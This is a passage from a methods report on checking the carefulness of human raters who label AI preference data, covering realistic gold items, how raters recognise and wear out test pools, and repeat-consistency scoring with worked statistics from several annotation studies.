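Liu, Cai and colleagues tested whether gold items that resemble ordinary work reveal more than attention checks. They recruited 90 people through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, and asked each to choose the safer response in nine comparisons, two of which were gold. For 45 raters, the gold items were realistic comparisons whose answers a reward model predicted with near certainty. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular response. Raters who got both right received a bonus worth half their base payment.

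The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven comparisons.

| Type of gold item | Raters who passed both | Raters who missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Realistic items separated the raters better than attention checks did, as the researchers had predicted, but the evidence is weak. Each rater made seven comparisons, so the 11.1-point gap for realistic items is less than one comparison, and the 7.0-point gap for attention checks is about half of one. The difference between the gaps is 4.1 points. Its standard error would be about 5 points if half the raters in each group had passed, which is close to the best case for precision, and larger if most had passed. A repeat of the experiment could easily find no advantage for realistic items, or an advantage for attention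 checks.

Two gold items are also too few to classify a rater. Under the coin-flip model, someone who ignores half the comparisons gets each clear gold item right 75% of the time and passes both 56% of the time. The groups that passed probably included many raters who were not very careful, which would make both gaps smaller than they would be with a longer test.

The setting differed from ordinary preference work in two ways. First, the task description told raters that there was an attention check, that it looked like the other questions, and that their bonus depended on it. This gave them a reason to be careful throughout, or to look for the check. Second, the researchers chose the other seven comparisons to have fairly clear answers so that they could score them. Many comparisons in a real queue have no clear answer, and nobody knows whether passing gold items predicts careful work on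 those.

The result is still plausible, because raters can recognize an attention check as soon as they read its instruction. Realistic gold items are probably the better test for that reason alone, but this experiment does not show how much better they are.

### How raters come to recognise gold items

Small differences in presentation can reveal that an item is a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center plants mock cases among its analysts' real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) lists packaging, paperwork, materials and case numbers among the details that reveal declared tests. Before starting, the centre's quality staff studied how real evidence arrived, then copied the usual containers, wording and types of offence. Between 2015 and 2018 they submitted 973 mock cases, and analysts discovered 51 of them,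 about one in 19. The true number may be higher, since analysts might not have mentioned every suspicion.

In preference work, the equivalent clues are mostly stylistic. Prompts all written by one person may share a tone, a typical length or unusually good spelling, while real users leave out punctuation, change the subject and ask for two things at once. Responses that come from an older model or were edited by hand can also stand out.

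Raters can also recognise gold items when they are unusually easy. Airport security systems test screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In interviews for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners described visual flaws in some of the images, and weapons placed where no terrorist would put them because they would be too easy to find. Similarly, a preference rater who has spent an hour on closely matched pairs will notice one in which a response is absurd. This is hard to avoid because gold items need clear answers, and certainty-based selection picks the clearest. Ordinary comparisons that are just as easy help hide the gold items, so an organisation should not filter them out of the queue.

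Reuse and feedback also expose gold items. A rater who sees a comparison again has reason to suspect a test, even without remembering the first answer. Immediate feedback also reveals that the item was a test and what the accepted answer is. CVAT warns that annotators may start to recognise test images when the pool is small, especially with immediate feedback.

An organisation can check for the first two problems before using a gold set by mixing 20 gold items with 80 ordinary comparisons and asking a colleague who hasn't seen them to pick the 20 most likely to be tests. Someone choosing at random would find four gold items on average, and eight or more less than 2% of the time. If the colleague finds eight or more, their reasons for picking them will show what needs fixing.

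### How long a pool of 60 lasts

Suppose an organisation has 60 gold items, and each rater judges 300 comparisons a week, 5% of them gold. Each rater then sees 15 gold items a week, so the pool lasts 4 weeks, or 1,200 comparisons. From the fifth week, the rater has already seen every gold item.

The pool lasts four weeks only if the software remembers what each rater has seen. If it draws from all 60 items at random each time, the chance that a rater gets through the first week's 15 without a repeat is

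(59/60) × (58/60) × … × (46/60) ≈ 15%.

About 85% of raters would therefore see at least one repeat in their first week.

Heavier testing at the start uses up the pool even faster. A new rater whose items are 20% gold will see 60 gold items in the first week and have none left for the second. Appen recommends between 50 and 100 test questions per job and shows each contributor a question only once. That may be enough for a short job, but a rater who stays for months needs a steady supply of new questions.

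Adding raters does not change when repeats begin, but it exposes each gold item to more people. With 100 raters, the organisation shows gold items 1,500 times a week, or 25 times per item. After four weeks, all 100 raters have seen all 60 items, and any of them could have discussed an item with colleagues or posted it online. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) showed that colluding workers could infer which items were gold, even under some randomisation. It also found that the workers spent longer on those items without neglecting the rest.

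### Signs that raters recognise gold items

Higher accuracy on old gold items than on new ones is the most direct sign that raters recognise the old items, but it can have innocent explanations, such as the new items being harder. To rule this out, the organisation can write 60 items together, use a random 30 first and keep the other 30 in reserve. When it later mixes the reserve items with the old ones, any large difference in pass rates should come from exposure, because the split was random.

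With 100 raters, a week of mixed testing gives 750 answers to the old items and 750 to the new ones. If average accuracy is about 90% and pass rates typically differ by about 5 points from item to item, a gap of more than about 4 points between old and new items is unlikely to be due to chance. For a single rater, the margin of error would be about 10 points even after ten weeks, with 75 answers of each kind.

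Spending longer on gold items is a second sign that a rater recognises them. Gold items may take longer if they contain a fact to check, so the organisation should compare the rater with other raters. If most raters spend about 60 seconds on both gold and ordinary comparisons of a given length, one who spends 95 seconds on gold items and 60 on the rest may be recognising the gold items. However, a rater can slow down on an item that looks suspicious and still judge the others properly.

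The most worrying sign is a gold score far above the result of a blind audit, in which an expert judges a random sample of the rater's ordinary comparisons without seeing the rater's choices. Studies in forensic science give reason to expect such gaps when people know which items are tests. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as routine work than on declared tests. *Blind testing in firearms* also notes research in which analysts behaved differently in tests and in casework.

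Audit scores will be lower than gold scores even for honest raters, because ordinary comparisons are harder and experts disagree about them. Suppose a typical rater scores 92% on gold items and agrees with the expert on 75% of audited comparisons. Another rater scores 96% on gold items but agrees with the expert on only 58 of 100 audited comparisons. The gold score suggests a commitment rate of 0.92. To read the audit, the organisation can use the typical rater to work out how much the experts' disagreements reduce agreement:

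0.75 = 1/2 + c × 0.84/2, so c ≈ 0.6.

The second rater's 58% then gives a commitment rate of 0.08 × 2/0.6, or about 0.27. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the standard error of the audit score is only about 5 points. The rater may be careful only on items that look like tests. But a careful rater with unusual tastes could produce the same two scores, because good gold items don't depend on taste and ordinary comparisons often do. The organisation should ask for the rater's reasons on some of the disputed comparisons before drawing a conclusion.

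### Renewing the pool

Fresh items are the main defence. If each rater sees 15 gold items a week, the organisation needs at least 15 new ones a week to avoid repeats, however many raters it has. At the earlier estimate of about $18 to approve an item, that would cost about $270 a week, plus the time of whoever writes them. The approval cost per showing is 18 cents with 100 raters and $6 with three.

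An exposure limit also restricts how many people see an item. If the organisation with 100 raters retires each gold item after 50 showings, its 1,500 showings a week will use up 30 items, and the weekly cost will double to about $550. A strict limit also makes the gold set less reliable. The organisation needs about 40 answers from strong raters to tell whether an item's key is questionable, so it would have to retire an item soon after collecting enough answers to check it. New items also have uncertain pass rates, which makes it harder to adjust raters' scores for difficulty.

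Retired items can still be used as training examples, with their answers and reasons. Some software makes replacing them awkward. In CVAT's honeypot mode, customers can exclude or swap test images after creating a task but cannot add new ones to the pool, so a long project would have to run as a series of shorter tasks.

Small teams can save money by drawing gold items from live work. In Khan's system, a call becomes gold once trusted people, such as doctors, have completed all its annotations as part of their own work. The pool therefore grows without anyone writing items for it, and its items automatically resemble the rest. A fixed pool of 60 could run out in ten working days, because each of the three annotators could do up to two batches a day and see six gold calls in them.

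This works less well for preferences, because one trusted person's choice is a weak answer key. By the earlier estimate, having three experts judge each live comparison costs about $3.50 per usable item. It also leaves more doubtful keys than a carefully written set.

As an alternative to inserting gold items beforehand, Liu, Cai and colleagues mention having experts judge comparisons after the rater has finished them. The rater cannot recognise these tests, because nobody has chosen them when the rater does the work. But each expert judgment usually tests only one person, so at $3.50 per usable comparison, this is cheaper than writing $18 gold items for a team of five or fewer, and more expensive for a larger one. Even a large organisation should do some of these blind audits, because it needs them to find out whether raters recognise its gold items.

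Live items also need a policy for changes to the answer key. Khan's system saves a copy of the answer when it places a call in a batch, so a doctor's later edits do not change scores that annotators have already received. Appen instead updates contributors' scores when a customer corrects or disables a test question, so those who had failed because of that question can return to work. Saving a copy protects raters from unexplained changes, but it preserves an unfair score if the original key was wrong. The best policy is to save the copy, ignore minor edits, and recalculate scores openly when someone finds a real mistake.

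## Setting up repeated pairs

Approving a gold item costs about $18 in judgments, whereas a repeated pair needs no author or answer key. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes repeating items, or test–retest, as the standard way to measure whether annotators agree with themselves, and notes that it takes time and money. In a preference project, each repeat requires one new label. A rater who always clicks the left response can score 100% or 0% on self-agreement, depending on whether the organisation keeps the responses in the same positions or swaps them for the second showing.

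### Which pairs to repeat, and how many

The simplest method is to draw the repeats at random from each rater's finished comparisons, as Liu, Wang and colleagues propose. The repeats then have the same mix of topics, lengths and difficulty as the rest of the rater's work. If a rater does 300 comparisons a week and 5% are repeats, that gives 15 repeats. If another 5% are gold items, the rater still produces 270 new labels.

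Drawing repeats at random for each rater can be unfair, because some raters may get harder pairs. Suppose careful raters agree with themselves 95% of the time on clear pairs and 65% of the time on close ones. A careful rater whose 20 repeats include 15 clear pairs should match on 17.5 of them on average, while one with 15 close pairs should match on only 14.5. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of people's preferences about robot behaviour, avoided this problem by repeating the same 20 scenarios, drawn at random from its 1,800, for every participant.

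A fixed set of repeats suits a short study better than a long contract, because the items become familiar once a rater has taken it. Twenty repeats, like 20 gold items, are too few to judge one rater. For continuing work, it is better to draw new repeats each week and give every rater the same mix of topics and lengths.

The organisation should leave out pairs that the rater has since received feedback on, and pairs affected by a guideline change, because a changed answer may then be an improvement. The software must also store the original responses, because a rater shown new responses to the same prompt would be judging a different pair. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, returning participants saw the same queries and saved responses, with their earlier choices hidden.

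### How long to wait

Researchers have rarely paid much attention to the delay before an item is repeated. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Fifteen of those did not give enough information to work out the delay. Most of the others repeated items in the same session, and the longest delays were about a year.

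Repeating a pair within the same session partly tests memory. Memory probably affects careful raters more than careless ones, since someone who clicked without reading has little to remember. A careful rater with a 70% chance of favouring the first response each time they read a pair afresh would make the same choice on two fresh readings 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If they remember half of their earlier choices and stick to them, this rises to 79%. A short delay can still expose raters who choose at random, but it makes careful raters' preferences look firmer than they are and makes the repeat easier to notice.

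Raters tend to become less consistent as the delay between repeats grows. Li, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, had annotators match Chinese characters to English words under detailed rules. The annotators' agreement with their own earlier work, on a measure where 100% is perfect, was 98.2% after one week, 97.1% after two weeks and 94.5% after a month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had people rate how positive or negative 180 words and phrases were, then rate them again a few minutes to a few days later. The share of ratings that changed increased with the interval.

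The decline may level off. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had people label possible hate speech twice, two to eight weeks apart. They saw no further fall in consistency after the first two weeks and suggested that a two-week gap may be long enough. But they had only 22 annotators and few of the longer intervals. None of these three studies involved choosing between AI responses, which are longer than single words and may be easier to remember.

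Long delays cause their own problems, because the rater may change in the meantime. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label the same texts before and after a long project on recognising social influence. They became significantly faster, and the paper notes that perfect agreement with their earlier labels would have ruled out any gain in competence. A preference rater who has learned to check facts will also reverse some early choices, and each of those improvements lowers the rater's consistency score.

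Even experts reinterpret familiar categories over time. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the plot, then repeat the task after gaps of five weeks to ten months. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but often changed the labels. The expert had designed the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it could not explain the changes. This is only one person doing an unusual task, but it shows why an organisation should not assume that a rater who changes an answer after several months was careless.

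With long delays, some annotators also drop out. Of the 30 annotators who began the first task in the experiment by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, only 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks, with two weeks between rounds. Those who return may be more conscientious than those who don't.

For raters on long contracts, two weeks is a reasonable default delay between the two showings of a pair. A rater who does 300 comparisons a week will see about 600 others in that time. On a shorter contract, a few days is better than a few minutes. An organisation with 100 raters can also test the delay by randomly assigning half of one week's 1,500 repeats to a three-day delay and the other half to a two-week delay. If consistency is around 80%, a difference of more than about 4 percentage points between the halves is unlikely to be chance. If the difference is smaller, the organisation can use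 the shorter delay and get evidence about new raters sooner.

### Keeping or reversing the order

The second showing can keep the two responses in the same positions or swap them. The software should check whether the rater chose the same response, not whether they clicked the same button. The table gives the expected repeat consistency for four kinds of rater.

| Rater's habit | Order kept | Order reversed | Half of each |
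|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the left response | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Judges carefully and has stable preferences | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The organisation should reverse the left-right order in a random half of the repeated pairs and score the two halves separately. If it always kept the order, a rater who clicked left every time without reading would get a perfect score. If it always reversed the order, the organisation would catch that rater, but a moderately low score could come from either position bias or unstable choices. A combined score would hide this difference, because a rater who always clicks left and one who chooses at random would both get about 50%.

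Most real raters mix these habits. Suppose a rater judges a share η of pairs carefully, with stable preferences, picks the left response on a share b, and flips a coin on the rest. If the rater treats a pair the same way at both showings, then

consistency with the order kept = η + b + (1 − η − b)/2

consistency with the order reversed = η + (1 − η − b)/2.

Subtracting the score with the order reversed from the score with the order kept gives b, and adding the two scores and subtracting 1 gives η. A rater who scores 90% with the order kept and 70% with it reversed therefore has b = 0.2 and η = 0.6, and chooses at random on the remaining fifth of pairs.

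This calculation needs a lot of data. With 20 repeats in each order, the standard error of the difference is about 12 points, so a 20-point gap could still be due to chance. The gap also shrinks, to an average of b², if the rater drifts in and out of the habit between showings. The same rater would then score about 70% with the order kept and 66% with it reversed.

Ordinary comparisons measure position bias more efficiently than repeated pairs do, if the software randomly chooses which response goes on the left. A rater with b = 0.2 will pick the left response 60% of the time, whether or not the habit is the same at both showings. In a week of 300 comparisons, that is about 3.5 standard errors above 50%. The organisation can use the share of left picks to find position bias and the repeats to find instability.

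An average over all raters is less informative than per-rater figures. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes human preferences collected by NVIDIA, reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the response that raters saw second. It considers the effect small and suggests that the later response may make a stronger impression. But the same average could come from every rater slightly favouring the second response or from one in twenty always picking it.

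Some studies use only reversed copies. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and AI evaluators in several languages, duplicated a random 10% of its comparisons with the options flipped. Verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, which suggests that neither position bias nor instability was a large problem. A low score would have been harder to interpret, because either could have caused it. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) gave people 15 pairs and 15 reversed copies, and calculated each person's bias by dividing their number of biased pairs by 15. If a pair counts as biased whenever the person picks the same position twice, someone choosing at random would get a bias score of about 50%.

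*Language Model Council* (2024) has AI judges compare each pair several times in both orders and averages over every combination, so that random inconsistency is not mistaken for an effect of position. Few people would tolerate judging the same pair that often, so a human rater's repeats have to be spread over many pairs.

No choice of order will catch the rater who always picks the longer response. That takes gold items balanced for length.

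### Scoring ties and changes of strength

Repeat consistency, like gold accuracy, should depend on which response the rater prefers, not how strongly. On a long scale, requiring an exact match makes raters look much less reliable. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that 37% of repeated ratings on their nine-point scale changed, but those moved by only 1.27 points on average.

Ties make the score harder to define. Suppose a rater judges 40 repeated pairs and chooses the same response both times on 26, opposite responses on 6, a tie only once on 5, and a tie both times on 3. The score is 65% (26 of 40) if every tie counts as a failure, 72.5% (29 of 40) if two ties count as a match, and 81% (26 of 32) if the organisation leaves out every pair with a tie. The organisation should therefore choose a rule before it sees any results.

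Allowing ties also changes the consistency expected from guessing. *mimeo* (2026), which used AI models as judges and swapped the order of the answers, notes that consistency cannot be compared directly with 50% when a judge can call a tie, because chance agreement depends on how often the judge does so. If a rater calls a tie at random on a share t of comparisons and flips a coin on the rest, and two ties count as a match, the rater's expected consistency is t² + (1 − t)²/2. That is 50% with no ties, 36% when a fifth of the answers are ties, and 66% when four fifths are.

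Leaving out pairs with a tie brings the expected score for random guessing back to 50%, so this is the best rule for the main score. The share of ties should be reported next to that score, as with gold scores. "Neither valid" answers should be handled the same way.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses a stricter rule. In every pair it repeated, the participant had first preferred one response, and the repeat counted as consistent only if they preferred that response again. A change from "slightly better" to "about the same" therefore counted as inconsistent, just as a complete reversal did. The study also split its results by the strength of the first choice, and strong preferences were more consistent than slight ones.

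Organisations should record strength of preference for the same reason. On a six-point scale, a rater who moves from "Response 1 slightly better" to "Response 2 slightly better" has moved one step, which may mean only that the pair was close. A reversal is more worrying if either rating was "much better". Someone who clicks at random will produce such a reversal on about 28% of repeats, while a careful rater who is unsure only about close pairs should produce far fewer.

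### Self-consistency monitoring

Liu, Wang and colleagues judge preference raters against their own earlier work, as Graham and colleagues did with translation raters, and call this self-consistency monitoring. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the N comparisons assigned to one rater and select n of them at random.
2. Put a second copy of those n in the queue, so that the rater judges N + n in all.
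3. Give each repeated pair a 1 if the two labels match and a 0 if they don't.
4. Use the results to decide whether the rater's commitment rate meets the target or falls to the penalty threshold.

To connect the share of matches with the commitment rate η, they assume that a rater either treats a repeated pair carefully at both showings, with probability η, or flips a coin at both. Coin flips match half the time. Careful judgments match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ (delta) measures how unstable the rater's preferences are under full care. At δ = 0 careful judgments always match, and at δ = 1 they match no more often than coin flips. The expected consistency is therefore

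η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

A rater with η = 0.8 should score 90% when δ = 0, the same as on perfectly clear gold items, and 82% when δ = 0.2.

The value of δ depends on how unsure a rater is between the two responses. If a careful rater favours the first response with within-person probability p and judges independently each time, two judgments match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so δ = 4p(1 − p). Even at p = 0.9, δ is 0.36, and a rater who never loses concentration but has that much doubt about every pair will match on only 82% of repeats.

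The score cannot separate η from δ because it depends only on the product η(1 − δ). Liu, Wang and colleagues expect δ to be small for a fully committed rater, which is plausible when one response is clearly better. Ghafouri and colleagues give reasons to doubt that δ is small for questions about values, where people may form a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice.

### Comparison with expert audits

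Liu, Wang and colleagues compare repeats with expert audits, in which experts had to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater on three of the four datasets. Checking someone who labels 1,000 comparisons a week could mean inspecting several hundred of them every week. They point out that a company that can afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead, and would then need a way to check the experts.

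They then calculated how well repeats would distinguish a fully committed rater from one with η = 0.8 or 0.9. On the two datasets they show, over a wide range of sample sizes, the largest possible error with repeats was smaller than the smallest possible error with an expert audit. The advantage was greatest on PKU, where most pairs divide people almost evenly. Repeats can beat this limit on audits because the second label adds information that a single label does not contain.

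Their condition for repeats to do better is

1 − δ ≥ c̄,

where c̄ is the average of c, the measure of how closely the preferences of rater and expert align. When each favours the same response with probability 0.8, c is 0.36. Repeats then do better if δ is at most 0.64, which only requires careful raters to match themselves 68% of the time. When each favours the same response with probability 0.95, c is 0.81, and careful raters must match themselves at least 90.5% of the time.

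Whether the condition holds depends on why people disagree. Suppose careful people split 70 to 30 on every pair. If 70% of them always prefer the first response and 30% always prefer the second, each person always repeats their answer and δ is 0. Repeats then work very well, while an audit by an expert from the same population has c = 0.16. But if every person picks the first response 70% of the time, δ is 0.84 and 1 − δ is also 0.16, so the advantage disappears. An expert who always chose the majority response would raise c to 0.4 and make the audit better. Repeats are therefore most useful when people disagree with each other but each person's preferences are stable.

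The comparison uses existing datasets and modelled behaviour, not a field trial. Liu, Wang and colleagues chose values for δ instead of measuring it in paid raters over a realistic delay. They also test only how well each method detects random answering, although an expert can catch consistent errors that repeated pairs miss. The paper also bases payment contracts on the consistency score, so an error in the model could affect raters' pay.

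### When a rater's attention lapses independently

The model's weakest assumption is that a rater who is careful at the first showing is also careful at the second. This makes sense if the pair itself causes the lapse, for example because both responses are very long, but less sense if the rater was tired or distracted, especially when the showings are two weeks apart. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, keeps the rest of the model but assumes that the rater's lapses at the two showings are independent.

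The rater is then careful at both showings with probability η², and only those pairs can match more often than chance. If either label is a coin flip, the two match half the time. Expected consistency becomes

1/2 + η²(1 − δ)/2.

For η = 0.8 and δ = 0, this is 1/2 + 0.64/2 = 82%, whereas the original formula gives 90%. An organisation that put 82% into the original formula would get η = 0.64 and conclude that the rater neglects 36% of the work, when the true figure is 20%.

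The table shows how the assumption affects the number of repeats needed to tell a commitment rate of 0.8 from one of 0.95, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

| Lapses and instability | Score at η = 0.8 | Score at η = 0.95 | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at both showings, δ = 0 | 90% | 97.5% | about 100 |
| Same at both showings, δ = 0.2 | 82% | 88% | about 380 |
| Independent, δ = 0 | 82% | 95.1% | about 60 |
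| Independent, δ = 0.2 | 75.6% | 86.1% | about 150 |

Independent lapses lower everyone's score but widen the gap between the two raters' scores, so repeats become a better test if the organisation uses the right formula. With the wrong formula, it can fail a rater far more often than it expects. Under the original formula with δ = 0, a pass mark of 95 out of 100 fails the rater with η = 0.95 about 4% of the time, but if lapses are independent, that rater fails 36% of the time.

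Lapses probably depend partly on the pair and partly on the moment, and an organisation can check this with its own data. For raters who score about 90% on clear gold items, which implies η = 0.8, it can measure consistency on repeated pairs with an equally obvious winner, where δ should be close to zero. Consistency should be near 90% if lapses depend on the pair and near 82% if they depend on the moment. About 300 such repeats, pooled across raters, would be enough to distinguish the two models.

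## What repeat consistency reveals

A rater who reads every response closely could still choose the same response both times on only 68% of a large set of repeated pairs. Flipping a coin would give 50%, so an organisation might consider the score poor and wrongly conclude that the rater neglects much of the work.

### What a score of 68% can mean

For a careful rater who picks the favoured response with within-person probability p on each fresh reading, expected consistency, C, is, as before,

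C = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives

p = 1/2 + √(2C − 1)/2.

For C = 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and p is 0.8. This rater picks the favoured response four times in five, which most people would call a clear preference, but still changes their answer on nearly a third of repeats. Economists describe such choices with random utility models, in which each option has a steady value to a person plus a random part that changes from one choice to the next. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which is one of these models, p = 0.8 means the rater values the favoured response about 1.4 points more than the other.

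A rater who often guesses but otherwise has perfectly stable preferences can also score 68%. In the formula from Liu, Wang and colleagues, consistency depends only on the product η(1 − δ), which is 0.36 at this score. If δ is zero, η is 0.36, so the rater guesses on 64% of the pairs. If guesses occur independently at the two showings, the score depends on η² instead, and the rater guesses on 40% of showings.

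A careful rater might also have a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and none on the other 64%. Forced to choose, this rater picks at random on those 64% and so scores 68% too.

| Repeat consistency | Chance of picking the favoured response, if the rater is always careful and equally unsure of every pair | Share judged with care, if preferences are stable and lapses depend on the pair | Share judged with care, if preferences are stable and lapses are independent |
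|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 20% | 45% |
| 68% | 80% | 36% | 60% |
| 75% | 85% | 50% | 71% |
| 82% | 90% | 64% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 80% | 89% |

Gold items can help separate these cases. Suppose two raters both have a repeat consistency of 68%, but one gets 95% of clear gold items right and the other gets 70%. Their commitment rates are then about 0.9 and 0.4. If lapses depend on the pair, the first rater's careful judgments match 70% of the time and the second's match 95% of the time. The first rater's inconsistency therefore comes mostly from being unsure, and the second's mostly from not paying attention. This reasoning fails if a rater recognises gold items and takes more care over them than over ordinary ones.

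### Ten people asked again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, provides one of the few measured repeat rates for choices between AI responses. Participants compared two responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on stored facts about them. A language model had screened 100 candidate pairs for each person and kept the 15 in which those facts made the biggest difference. When ten participants returned three days later, they preferred the same response again in 51 of 75 comparisons.

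| First choice | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 59.7% to 84.4% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 40.7% to 74.5% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 56.8% to 77.5% |

For a rater who is always careful and equally unsure about every pair, the overall interval corresponds to a p between 0.68 and 0.87. This range is too narrow because the 75 repeats came from only ten people. If some people are much more consistent than others, a different ten could have produced quite a different average.

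The evidence here that people stick to strong preferences more than to slight ones is weak, though the idea is plausible. The gap is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 36 points. If both kinds of preference were equally stable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. A study would need roughly 150 repeats of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

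Because the slight preferences were less consistent, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* built and tested its model only on the "much better" comparisons, which left 291 of 673. That may well have been sensible, but the decision was based on repeat data for only 29 slight preferences.

The study's strict rule on ties also affects the score, and the published results do not separate changes to "about the same" from complete reversals. If 8 of the 24 changes were to a tie, consistency on the remaining pairs would be 51 of 67, or 76%. The rule also lowers the score expected from chance. Ties made up 18% of the study's judgments, and someone who chose at random and called ties that often would match 41% of the time.

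### Repeated rankings of translations

Machine translation researchers measured repeat consistency long before chatbots became common. In *Findings of the 2010 Joint Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2010), judges ranked five translations of each sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs and recorded whether the first translation was better than, worse than or equal to the second.

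Judges worked in batches of 20 screens. Two screens in each batch repeated earlier ones with the same translation systems, possibly only a few minutes later. Judges gave the same verdict on 75.5% of repeated pairs. The rate fell to 73.4% without the human reference translations, which judges usually ranked first. The comparable figure for 2009 was 70.7%.

With three possible verdicts, the researchers put chance agreement at 33.3%, so the percentages are not directly comparable with consistency on a choice between two responses. The kappa coefficient corrects for this:

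κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

| Study | What people judged | Delay | Chance level | Same both times | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which of two AI responses was better | Three days | 41% | 68.0% | 0.46 |
| Callison-Burch and colleagues, with reference translations | Whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another | Within a batch of 20 screens | 33.3% | 75.5% | 0.63 |
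| Callison-Burch and colleagues, without reference translations | The same | The same | 33.3% | 73.4% | 0.60 |

The kappa of 0.46 for AI responses depends on the estimated chance level, and would be 0.36 with chance at 50%. The translation judges still have the higher kappa, but they had the shorter delay and could remember more of their earlier choices, so the table does not show that translations are easier to judge consistently.

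Researchers have described this level of agreement very differently. Callison-Burch and colleagues called it "substantial", following a conventional scale for kappa. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012), reviewing how people evaluate translations, described judges' agreement with themselves on repeated pairs as low. Both descriptions are reasonable. Random changes of mind largely average out when researchers rank translation systems using tens of thousands of judgments, but a preference dataset with one label per pair has no other judgments of that pair to average with.

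The translation figures also help separate instability from differences between people. Without references, two different judges gave the same verdict 62.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for one judge asked twice. If every judge had the same probabilities of giving each verdict, the two figures would be equal. The gap of about 11 points reflects lasting differences between judges, plus any memory of what they had seen a few screens earlier. Judges still changed their own verdict on more than a quarter of the repeated pairs.

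Consistency depends on the question as well as the person. When Shvets's expert annotated the same myths months apart, kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for each segment's role. If an organisation compared one rater's consistency on close questions of tone with another's on factual questions, the difference would mostly reflect the questions.

### Changed scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

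Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in two existing datasets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored AI responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, then paired similar prompts that the same person had judged. The similarity cut-off was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more.

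| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median person's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM rate is hard to use because the paper gives two very different figures for it, 19.9% and 54.9%. The second comes from an appendix, which reports that 24,138 of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent at the same cut-off for similarity. Someone who moved the slider at random would produce differences of at least 15 points about 72% of the time. The lower figure is far below that, but the higher one is uncomfortably close to it. The rate also depends heavily on the threshold for inconsistency. In another check, with a looser definition of similar prompts, it fell from 54% to 21% when a difference had to be at least twice the person's own typical variation.

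Many of the PRISM pairs are also not true repeats. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the responses were also identical in only 65. In the other 71, the person was scoring different text, so a different score may have been right.

In PluriHarms, nobody judged the same prompt twice. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and the researchers themselves decided that four of these pairs differed in harmfulness. In one pair, for example, the first prompt asked how a particular school records and shares grades, and the second asked what personal details the school keeps about pupils. The second scored 23 points higher on average, as one might expect from people who had read both carefully.

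The three pairs with equivalent meanings are a better test. People's scores on these differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. But the pairs behaved differently from one another:

- For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average score was 80 with one wording and 65 with the other. Much of the change went in one direction, so people may have reacted in a similar way to a phrase such as "ignoring alarms".
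- For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of people changed their score by more than 30 points. These changes went both ways and largely cancelled out, so they look more like personal instability.
- For two harmless questions about executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, both averages were 6 and only 5% of people moved by more than 30 points.

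To find true repeats, the researchers narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. Among these, one person scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, and a third gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt.

These 44 cases show that large changes happen, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues started with only the pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 44 cases could have come from 50 repeats or from 5,000. They acknowledge that this design cannot show how common the problem is. A single person could also account for several of the cases, because three scores for one greeting make three pairs.

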